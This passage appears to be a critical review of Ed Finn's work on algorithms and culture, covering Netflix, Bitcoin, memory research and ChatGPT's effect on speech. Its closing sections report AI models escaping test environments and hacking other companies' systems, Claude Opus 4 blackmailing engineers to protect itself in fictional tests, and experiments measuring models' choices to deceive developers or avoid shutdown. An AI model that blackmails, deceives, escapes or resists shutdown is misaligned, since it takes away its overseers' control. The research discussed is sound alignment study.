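Viewing data record that someone finished a film, but not what the film was like. Netflix employed people to describe its films, and according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How to unlock the mystery of Netflix genres*, their tags covered the setting, the amount of violence, how the plot resolves and even the morality of the protagonist. Software combined the tags into very specific categories. The journalist Alexis Madrigal wrote a bot that went through the numbered web addresses of these micro-genres and found 76,897 of them. (Kara's review misprints the figure as 76,879.)

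A small vocabulary can produce a number this large, even though the number suggests an uncanny knowledge of taste. *Reverse-engineering Hollywood* (Angelica, 2014) quotes Madrigal's observation that the same adjectives, countries and types of film kept recurring. A hypothetical vocabulary of 20 adjectives, 15 countries, 20 types of film and 12 periods has 67 terms but allows 20 × 15 × 20 × 12 = 72,000 combinations.

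A surprising number of categories featured Raymond Burr, the star of the old television series *Perry Mason*, and Madrigal (2014) reports that even Todd Yellin, who created the system, was baffled. Finn, as quoted by van Es, sees this as an example of how people use magic to cover "causal gaps in complex systems". In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, however, he lists Perry Mason among the "precise but meaningless answers" that computers give to incoherent questions. This second reading seems better, because an output that its designer can't explain may as easily be a bug as a discovery.

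Finn also says that at Netflix "the humans are kept carefully out of the spotlight". Amatriain's paper fits this description, as it lists "rich metadata" among the company's data sources without mentioning anyone who writes tags. Finn calls the combination of staff and software a "cyborg apparatus", a term Gimse picks out.

### What the data did for *House of Cards*

In an early commission, Netflix ordered two seasons of *House of Cards*, a political drama based on a British series, without first paying for a pilot. Its data indicated that subscribers liked the films of the show's director, David Fincher, and would watch almost anything with the lead actor, Kevin Spacey, according to Marketplace's *5 numbers that matter to the 'House of Cards' creator* (2014).

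Sarandos has given several accounts of how much this mattered. Van Es notes that he called the series "generated by algorithm" in interviews. But he told the Carsey-Wolf Center that the project came to Netflix with its stars, scripts and showrunner already in place. When asked about licensing, he added that Netflix used data mostly to decide how much to pay for a title, not really to decide which titles to carry.

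In his best-known remark, made after a panel at the Sundance festival, *The Beauty of Big Data* (2015), Sarandos said that decisions were 70 percent data and 30 percent human judgment, "but the thirty needs to be on top ...". Kara reports only the 70 percent, which makes it sound as if the data usually decided. If judgment is on top, an executive can overrule the data every time, and the percentages describe at most how much of each goes into the discussion. By 2018 Sarandos had reversed them, to "70 percent gut and 30 percent data", as /Film's *Netflix Reveals More About How Its Data Works* reports. Neither ratio is a measurement. Van Es thinks this ambivalence suits a company that wants to look like both a technology firm and a patron of artists.

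Finn claims that the influence went beyond the purchase, writing on page 109 that an "aesthetic of abstraction permeates the show from inception to delivery". Kara objects that there is little evidence Fincher and his team worked this way, and statements by the showrunner, Beau Willimon, support the objection. Willimon told Marketplace that he saw almost no data on the series and wanted none. In Broadcasting & Cable's *Beau Willimon*, he recalled that both Netflix and the production company had promised to stay out of the creative side.

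Finn partly answers this on page 99, where he writes that after the initial investment, Netflix was using algorithms "to micromanage distribution, not production". The blog post *Netflix and Algorithms* (2023) quotes this line, which fits Willimon's account but is hard to reconcile with page 109. Gimse concludes from the book that Netflix tailored the content as well as the marketing.

The two-season order gives Finn better evidence than the supposed aesthetic does. Willimon said that knowing he had 26 hours let him plant details early in the first season that might return only at the end of the second, and spared him forced cliffhangers. If Netflix's data gave it the confidence to order two seasons, the data affected the plot without any writer seeing them. But the direct cause was a contract, and a television network with enough money and willingness to take the risk could have signed the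 same one.

Finn's account of distribution is well supported. Sarandos said that when Netflix promoted a new title, staff first guessed which of its attributes would appeal to which subscribers, then replaced those guesses with attributes drawn from the first couple of hundred people to rate it. Likely viewers saw *House of Cards* prominently, while someone who only watched *The Dukes of Hazzard* probably never saw an advertisement for it. Netflix has since extended this tailoring. Fortune (2024) reports that for *The Crown*, a subscriber who likes romance might get a trailer about Diana and Charles, while one who prefers politics might see the Queen meeting Margaret Thatcher. According to Quartz, Netflix also uses machine learning in production, to help with visual effects.

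### Algorithmic arbitrage

In finance, arbitrage means buying something in one market and selling it for more in another. Finn uses "algorithmic arbitrage" to mean making money from the gap between what computers can process and what people value. He applies the term to Netflix (p. 110, cited in Gimse). Sarandos's account of pricing suggests how this works. A network has a fixed number of hours to fill, so it needs a large audience for each programme. Netflix has no such limit and can find the scattered subscribers who will love an obscure series, so it may be worth more to Netflix than to a network.

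Finn applies the idea of arbitrage to Google as well. Its PageRank method estimates a page's importance from the links other pages make to it, so Google earns money from judgments that millions of people made for their own reasons. The comparison to finance is loose, though, because textbook arbitrage makes a profit without risk, whereas *House of Cards* could have failed.

### Cows, hidden workers and coins

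*Cow Clicker* was Ian Bogost's parody of Facebook games such as *FarmVille*. Players could click a picture of a cow once every six hours, earning a point each time. They could invite up to eight friends into a "pasture", where everyone gained from one another's clicks, and could buy a currency called "mooney" to skip the wait. Some 50,000 people joined, and the parody became a working example of the games it mocked. Bogost spoke of "revulsion and self-loathing". The case is useful for Finn's theory because the code was trivial and Bogost wanted the game to seem pointless, so the players must have supplied most of what made it a culture machine.

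Finn discusses work through the examples of Uber and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk lets customers send small tasks to anonymous people online, and is named after a chess-playing "automaton" with a person hidden inside. Amazon has called the service "artificial artificial intelligence". Uber shows passengers a cartoon map with a moving car. Finn calls this an "interface economy", because the screen determines how much each side knows about the other. He worries that "the imaginative work of empathy has been outsourced to the algorithm", as Selisker quotes him, because customers have less reason to think about who a stranger is if the company vouches for that person. This is plausible, but to show it Finn would need to compare these customers with those of an ordinary taxi firm, who may not think about the driver much either.

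Bitcoin replaces trust in a bank with trust in a calculation. Many computers hold copies of the same record of payments. To add a new batch, a computer has to search by trial and error for a number that solves a puzzle. The search is slow, but any other computer can check the answer at once. Anyone wanting to falsify an old payment would have to redo that work and then overtake the rest of the network. Finn concludes that the currency rests on an "algorithmic value system". The computing makes the record hard to forge, but the price of the coins still depends on what buyers will pay. Kara judges, more carefully, that Bitcoin shifts the problem of trust from law and politics to computation without solving it.

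### How to read a news feed

Finn calls his method for studying these systems "algorithmic reading". Its four aspects are process, abstraction, implementation and imagination. His example is Facebook's news feed, where he thinks the procedure that selects the top posts matters more than the posts themselves, which a conventional critic might interpret. He describes the thing to study as "a system in motion, a system of iterations".

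A reader would therefore start with process and ask what moves a post up or down. Abstraction covers what Facebook counts as friendship or popularity, including whether an angry comment counts the same as a kind one. Implementation covers the staff, the servers and the repairs, such as the changes Facebook made after the 2016 American election to slow the spread of false stories. Imagination covers what people believe the feed wants and how they act on that belief. Nick Denton, the founder of Gawker, wrote in 2015 that his company was a "slave to the Facebook algorithm". Finn argues that many such publishers write first for the program that distributes their work and only then for readers.

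These are good questions, but Kara finds Finn's discussion of the method rather short, and it doesn't explain how to settle a disagreement. Facebook keeps the selection process secret, so an outsider has to infer it. One could set up two accounts that differ only in one "like" and compare their feeds over a month. Finn's four headings would help decide what to vary, but the answer would come from the experiment.

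### What would the concept exclude?

Kara observes that scholars often use "algorithm" as a synecdoche, a part standing for the whole, citing the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie. In *Algorithm*, a draft essay for the site Culture Digitally, Gillespie warns that scholars are "more ready to proclaim the impact of algorithms than to say what they are". Finn is open to this criticism because the abstract of his first chapter, *What Is an Algorithm?*, promises "a definition of the algorithm as culture machine", which in Hill's terms confuses an abstract structure with a company that uses it. Still, Gillespie does not demand a single meaning, and *Occluded algorithms* (2019) finds that software professionals, too, sometimes use the word informally for whole systems. Keeping "algorithm" for the procedure and "culture machine" for the rest would avoid the confusion.

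Bogost's objection is more serious. He lists what goes into Google Maps: satellites, cars with cameras on their roofs, privacy law and data networks. He concludes, "That's not algorithmic culture – it's just, well, culture" (reproduced in The Living Library's *The Cathedral of Computation*). If Finn is right that the machine includes all these things, it is unclear why anyone should call it algorithmic.

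A television network of the 1960s meets the page 2 definition of a culture machine, since it had abstractions (audience ratings), processes (scheduling) and people. It also changed its programmes in response to the ratings, so adding the feedback loop to the definition doesn't exclude it. Finn could reply that networks relied on small samples, whereas Netflix records nearly everything its subscribers watch and gives each of them a different selection. These differences suggest a narrower definition, in which a culture machine is a system where a program chooses what each person sees, using records of how people responded to its earlier choices. This excludes the network, as well as long division and a payroll system. But a sharp concept probably can't cover all of Finn's examples. This one also excludes Bitcoin, which chooses nothing for anyone to see, and probably *Cow Clicker*, whose rules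 were the same for all players.

The comparison of Google with the *Encyclopédie*, the eighteenth-century French encyclopedia edited by Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert, has a similar weakness. Finn writes that the *Encyclopédie* "took on the same radical project" before Google did. Kara replies that one enterprise is commercial and the other philosophical, but the *Encyclopédie* was also partly commercial, since its publishers sold it by subscription and hoped for a profit. A better objection comes from Finn's own 2017 essay, where he says that Google tailors its results to the person searching. Two people using Google therefore may not see the same page, whereas readers of the *Encyclopédie* could open the same article and argue about it.

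In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, published in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans (2025) make a related proposal about newer systems. They compare large language models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered, and argue against seeing the models mainly as intelligent agents in the making. A market price, for instance, condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number and discards the rest, much as Finn's abstractions do.

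Unlike Finn, they do not need to show that the new technology differs in kind from older institutions, so Bogost's objection hardly applies to their argument. They also describe the model as a technology that society uses, whereas Finn counts the users as parts of the machine and often calls algorithms collaborators. Their comparison works well when a model summarises what people have already written, but less well when it helps to find something new, such as a mathematical proof, because no one had that proof to pass on.

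## What algorithms want, and what happens to human agency

Finn does not mean his title literally, although culture machines include people, who do want things. When New Humanist asked him whether algorithms have intentions, he answered, "For the most part, no." His example is the match that the world chess champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. As Finn tells the story, the computer made a very strange move in the first game, and Kasparov took it as a sign of profound intelligence. This unsettled him so badly that he lost the second game and eventually the match. The move was the result of a bug, which IBM's engineers quietly corrected after the first game.

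Finn allows a partial exception for a program from Google's DeepMind that learned to play old Atari games. Watching it learn a brick-breaking game "raises the hair on the back of your neck", he says, and he suggests that if surprise is the measure of intention, algorithms will show more and more of it. But the bug surprised Kasparov too. Surprise depends on what the observer expected, so we can't use it to tell a plan from a fault. A better reason to make an exception for the Atari player is that it kept adjusting its play to raise its score. In that thin sense it had a goal, although people had chosen the goal and decided what earned points.

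### The two wants in *Her*

The book's figurative answer draws on *Her*, Spike Jonze's 2013 film about Theodore, a man who falls in love with Samantha, his computer's operating system. In Marshall's summary, algorithms want to know us completely and to climb the ladder in Plato's *Symposium*. On that ladder, a lover moves from desire for a body to the beauty of souls, then to laws and institutions, to knowledge, and finally to beauty itself. In the film, Samantha outgrows Theodore and leaves with all the other operating systems for somewhere outside the physical world.

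In Finn's account, what algorithms want is really what humans want. In the extract from the book, he writes that humanity has always had "twinned desires", for perfect knowledge of the universe and of ourselves, and he calls algorithms "mirrors for human intention". Engineers build these desires into their systems, and users bring the same desires to them.

Engineers, companies and users don't all want the same thing. Theodore enjoys being known, and the love story makes it easy to overlook that a company has a commercial reason to know its customers completely, whether or not they enjoy it. The ladder is also hard to find in real systems. Netflix can keep getting better at predicting what people will watch without moving on to laws or beauty. Marshall mentions mathematical results that nobody understands and self-driving cars whose engineers don't know exactly what the cars have learned.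 These are good examples of machines going beyond human understanding, but they don't show a machine seeking wisdom.

### The argument about thought

Systems that want nothing can still change what people think. Finn's argument that they do has roughly this form:

1. People get more and more of their ideas, vocabulary and contacts through computational systems.
2. People also change their own behaviour so that these systems can read it.
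3. What the systems cannot compute has no full place in shared culture.
4. So computational systems increasingly determine what people can imagine.

The third premise holds at most for what spreads online, which also weakens the conclusion. If a recommender never suggests a certain kind of novel, fewer people will come across it, but readers can still imagine it, and a friend or librarian may still give them one.

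Finn takes from Hayles the idea that people evolve together with their technical systems. He attributes this to "brain plasticity and changing social norms", so he means learning and custom, not genes. Such changes can reverse within a few years. Finn also draws on the philosopher Andy Clark's idea that language was a technology for thinking, which helped people start designing the surroundings they think in. The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler is gloomier. In a passage Marshall quotes, he writes that machines now bear the tools, while the human "becomes either the machine's servant or its assembler".

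Clark and Stiegler lead to different conclusions about agency. If people have always thought with tools, as Clark argues, then relying on Google is no more a loss of self than relying on words. Stiegler thinks people once controlled their tools and no longer do. To decide between them in a particular case, it helps to distinguish a changed habit, where people do something differently, from lost agency, where they can no longer do otherwise or somebody else makes the decision without their noticing.

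### Does Google change memory?

Finn writes that researchers have demonstrated that using Google changes "our memory practices", and that anyone over 30 can confirm this by counting the phone numbers they still know by heart. The best-known research is a 2011 paper in *Science* by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner, which reported four experiments. In one, described in the review *Smartphones and Cognition* (2017), participants typed newly learned trivia into a computer, some believing it would save what they typed and others that it would erase it. People who expected to have access later remembered less of the information but more about where to find it, according to the summary of the results in Hesselmann's *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (2020).

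Another experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. Participants tried to answer trivia questions and then named the colours in which words appeared. People are slower to name the colour of a word that is already on their mind, so a delay on words like "Google" after hard questions would suggest they were thinking of looking up the answer.

In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated this colour-naming experiment as part of a project on 21 social science findings, and did not reproduce the original result. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, a record of replications, lists p-values of 0.26 for the first round of data and 0.45 for both rounds together. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if there is no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings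 published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018) reports that the project found no significant evidence for eight of the 21 findings, and that its effects averaged about half the original size. Hesselmann then repeated the colour-naming task and also found no conclusive evidence.

These failures count against the claim that a hard question brings Google to mind. They don't test whether people remember less of what a computer saves for them, which is closer to what Finn says. A later meta-analysis, *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024), found stronger effects on phones than on computers, and weaker effects among people who already knew more. Some of the causation could run the other way, since people who know less have more reason to search.

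Even if the 2011 result is right, it seems to show a changed habit rather than a lost ability. The participants who expected the computer to erase their typing remembered more, so people could still memorise things when they had a reason to. Finn gives a better example of lost agency in the New Humanist interview, where he says many people have only a fuzzy idea of how their own cities are laid out because they rely on automated directions. Someone who can't get home without the phone has lost an ability, at least until they learn the streets again. But this is Finn's impression, and he cites no study for it.

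### Does ChatGPT change speech?

The evidence on vocabulary is more recent and more direct. For *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), which they have since extended, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". They studied speech because writers can paste such words from a chatbot without adopting them. They used software to pick out unscripted conversation and analysed 824,634 podcast episodes, about 737,000 hours.

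The difficulty is knowing how often people would have said "delve" if nobody had released ChatGPT. The researchers estimated this from other words. If y₁(t), …, yₙ(t) are the shares of episodes in month t that contain each of n comparison words, the estimate for "delve" is

ŷ(t) = w₁y₁(t) + … + wₙyₙ(t),

where the weights are at least zero and add up to 1. The researchers chose weights that made ŷ follow the real frequency of "delve" as closely as possible before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect.

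In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above the estimate between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business podcasts, but only 9% in a sample covering all topics, and use fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

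Use of "delve" then fell to 15% below the estimate in science and technology and 35% below it in the general sample. The decline began around the time OpenAI released a newer model for free. Newer models use the word less, so people may have encountered it less often. But less exposure should only bring a word back to its old level. A fall below that level suggests that some speakers were avoiding a word they recognised as a mark of AI writing. If so, they noticed an influence and resisted it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed high, perhaps because fewer people had noticed them.

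Yakura and colleagues also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that they had secretly told to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Because the words were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that the chatbot influenced people's word choice, at least for a few minutes.

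People pick up words from human partners in the same way, and adopting a word like "mug" does little harm, but millions of people now have the same partner. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar increase in words like "significant" in abstracts and talks at machine-learning conferences, based on more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 presentations. But conference speakers often prepare a text, so the podcasts are better evidence that people have absorbed the words.

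All of this supports Finn's first premise, since vocabulary is one of the things he says people take from machines. It doesn't establish his conclusion, because a person can start saying "delve" without thinking differently. It also doesn't test his second premise, that people make themselves easier for machines to read. Finn gives examples of that, such as people who alter their speech so a phone will understand them, or plan a weekend around selfies. In the Los Angeles Review of Books, Selisker also cites Finn's discussion of crowdfunding, which rewards people who know how to make a strong introductory video and post frequent updates. But human donors like a good video too, so it is hard to tell how much these people are adapting to the algorithm.

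### Collaboration and power

Finn is hopeful about much of this. He thinks people worry so much about renegade AI that they overlook how often they already work with machines. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, gave top players some of their most interesting games. He prefers the future in *Star Trek*, or in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where people and powerful machines live well together. In a later podcast interview with Bhargava, *AI's evolving role in art, storytelling and marketing*, he said that machines can't imagine as humans do because they have no bodies or bodily memories. In his view, a model that writes a haiku about a duck is simulating language, not imagining the duck. He thought it more interesting to ask how people could imagine better with machines.

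The critic David Golumbia is much less hopeful. Marshall quotes his claim that computerisation tends to favour authority and hierarchy, "the forces that justify existing forms of power". Finn replies that such critics accept the industry's picture of computing as pure, all-conquering reason, when real systems are porous.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that computers impose a single cold logic on society, but Golumbia's claim is about who benefits. Google takes in links, searches and emails from billions of people, so it is porous in Finn's sense, but its owners still keep the profits and decide how the system works. Finn offers as counterexamples crowdfunding, which lets people without much money raise it for a cause, and the use of Facebook and Twitter during the Arab Spring. Since Golumbia describes a tendency, a few exceptions don't refute him. Finn himself told ASU News in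 2017 that Silicon Valley's "pyramid of wealth" seemed to be getting pointier. In the podcast he went further, describing AI as a funnel that takes the creative work of millions without payment and enriches "a tiny sliver of humanity".

### Finn's remedies

Finn's main remedy in 2017 was literacy. He argued that people should know enough about a platform to give what his colleagues call "informed consent", and that someone who doesn't understand at a basic level how Facebook uses their information is "just a product being marketed to others". He advised readers to notice what a menu leaves out. For example, a viewer choosing among suggested films could ask which films are missing and why. He also recommended learning some symbolic logic, and something about the data centres that people forget when they picture the internet as a kind of spirit.

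The advice about menus is the most useful, and the advice about logic is less helpful than Finn suggests. He wants people to understand that algorithms rest on true and false, never "maybe". This is correct for the circuits, but a recommender built on them produces graded scores and predictions, and someone who expects a yes or no will misread its output.

Consent also requires the freedom to refuse, which a job applicant sorted by a program may not have. Literacy can help people notice an influence they had missed, as seems to have happened with "delve", but it doesn't give them an alternative.

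Finn relies on curators, editors and critics to remember what computers miss. He also calls for an "experimental humanities", in which scholars work directly with algorithms, playfully and while examining their own methods, instead of only writing about them. These people can restore options that computers leave out, but many of them depend on the same platforms to reach an audience. In the podcast, Finn proposed remedies better suited to unequal power, including more transparency about how the systems work and royalties for artists whose work contributes to an AI-made image. He was "not at all confident" that this would happen.

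### From "fairly unlikely" to an open question

In 2017 Finn told New Humanist that a *Terminator*-style future, in which machines turn on humanity, was "fairly unlikely". He was more concerned that people are "controlled by machines every day" through their smartphones. His October 2026 column opens with AI models that escaped their test environments and hacked into other companies' systems. He calls it an "existential question" whether AI companies are pursuing research that "could sideline humanity entirely". He doesn't answer the question or give a probability, but he no longer sets the possibility aside.

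Most of the column is about power. It discusses the historian Jill Lepore's *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, which argues that governments and companies now automate and control public discourse through digital systems. This focus puts Finn much closer to Golumbia than he was in 2017. He also attacks AI companies for saying that the technology is terribly dangerous and that they must build it as fast as possible.

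He answers that AI's apparent inevitability is "the result of human choices". That is true, but a single company may be unable to change the outcome. If each of several companies believes that its rivals will carry on regardless, each may carry on too, even though all of them would prefer to slow down. Someone then has to coordinate their choices to change the outcome.

### Do stories about AI shape AI?

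Finn also claims in the column that stories about what AI might be "shape what AI *actually becomes*". Language models learn by predicting text, and much of that text is about AI. A model that has to play an AI may therefore behave as AIs usually do in those stories. Finn returned to the idea in November, in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026), where he compares the *Terminator* films and *2001* to frightening bedtime stories and says developers need to improve their models' "imagination diet".

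Both columns cite Anthropic's research on tests that place a model in a fictional dilemma where it could protect itself or its goal by doing something wrong. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter public account, says that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers up to 96% of the time. The technical version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the model's safety training, mostly ordinary chats, had not prepared it to act on its own with software tools. The model therefore treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from general text. In a related test, a model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

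The researchers then had a model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. They trained a model on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these stories and then on ordinary chats, and compared it with a model trained only on the chats. The stories reduced the bad behaviour, although they were not specifically about blackmail. In a larger experiment, adding about 12,000 stories to a set of other documents reduced bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The best mixture of stories and documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

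So good stories do help, as Finn says. There is less evidence that frightening ones caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues think the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, but they did not test this by training a model without science fiction. They are also unsure why the new stories work, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have the same effect.

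Finn takes the research to mean that stating values isn't enough and that models need examples of the values in use. But training on examples alone, about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation, only reduced bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's responses also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3%. Training on conversations in which the assistant advised users about their own dilemmas worked as well as training on a set of near-copies of the test that was 28 times as large. Explanations seem to matter more than examples, and stories may be useful partly because a narrator can explain why a character acts.

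Tice, Radmard and colleagues come closer to testing Finn's claim directly in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch, changing only what the training text contained about AI. They gave each version thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them "misaligned", such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. Some scenarios matched topics in the documents they had added, while others came from textbooks they had held back.

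| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched topics | Misaligned choices, held-back topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added on badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added on well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

What people write about AI clearly affects these models' choices. But the experiment removed and added research and news as well as fiction, so it doesn't isolate the effect of stories. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task.

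The frightening material had a surprisingly small effect, and adding more of it made no difference on the held-back topics. After all four versions received the same further training in good behaviour, the one with the extra bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen more of it.

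Documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, and most of the benefit remained when the researchers added them only in the last tenth of the initial training. If the same is true of larger models, a developer can offset the influence of decades of frightening films about AI with fairly little training. How a model turns out would then depend more on the texts a developer adds than on the stories a culture has told.
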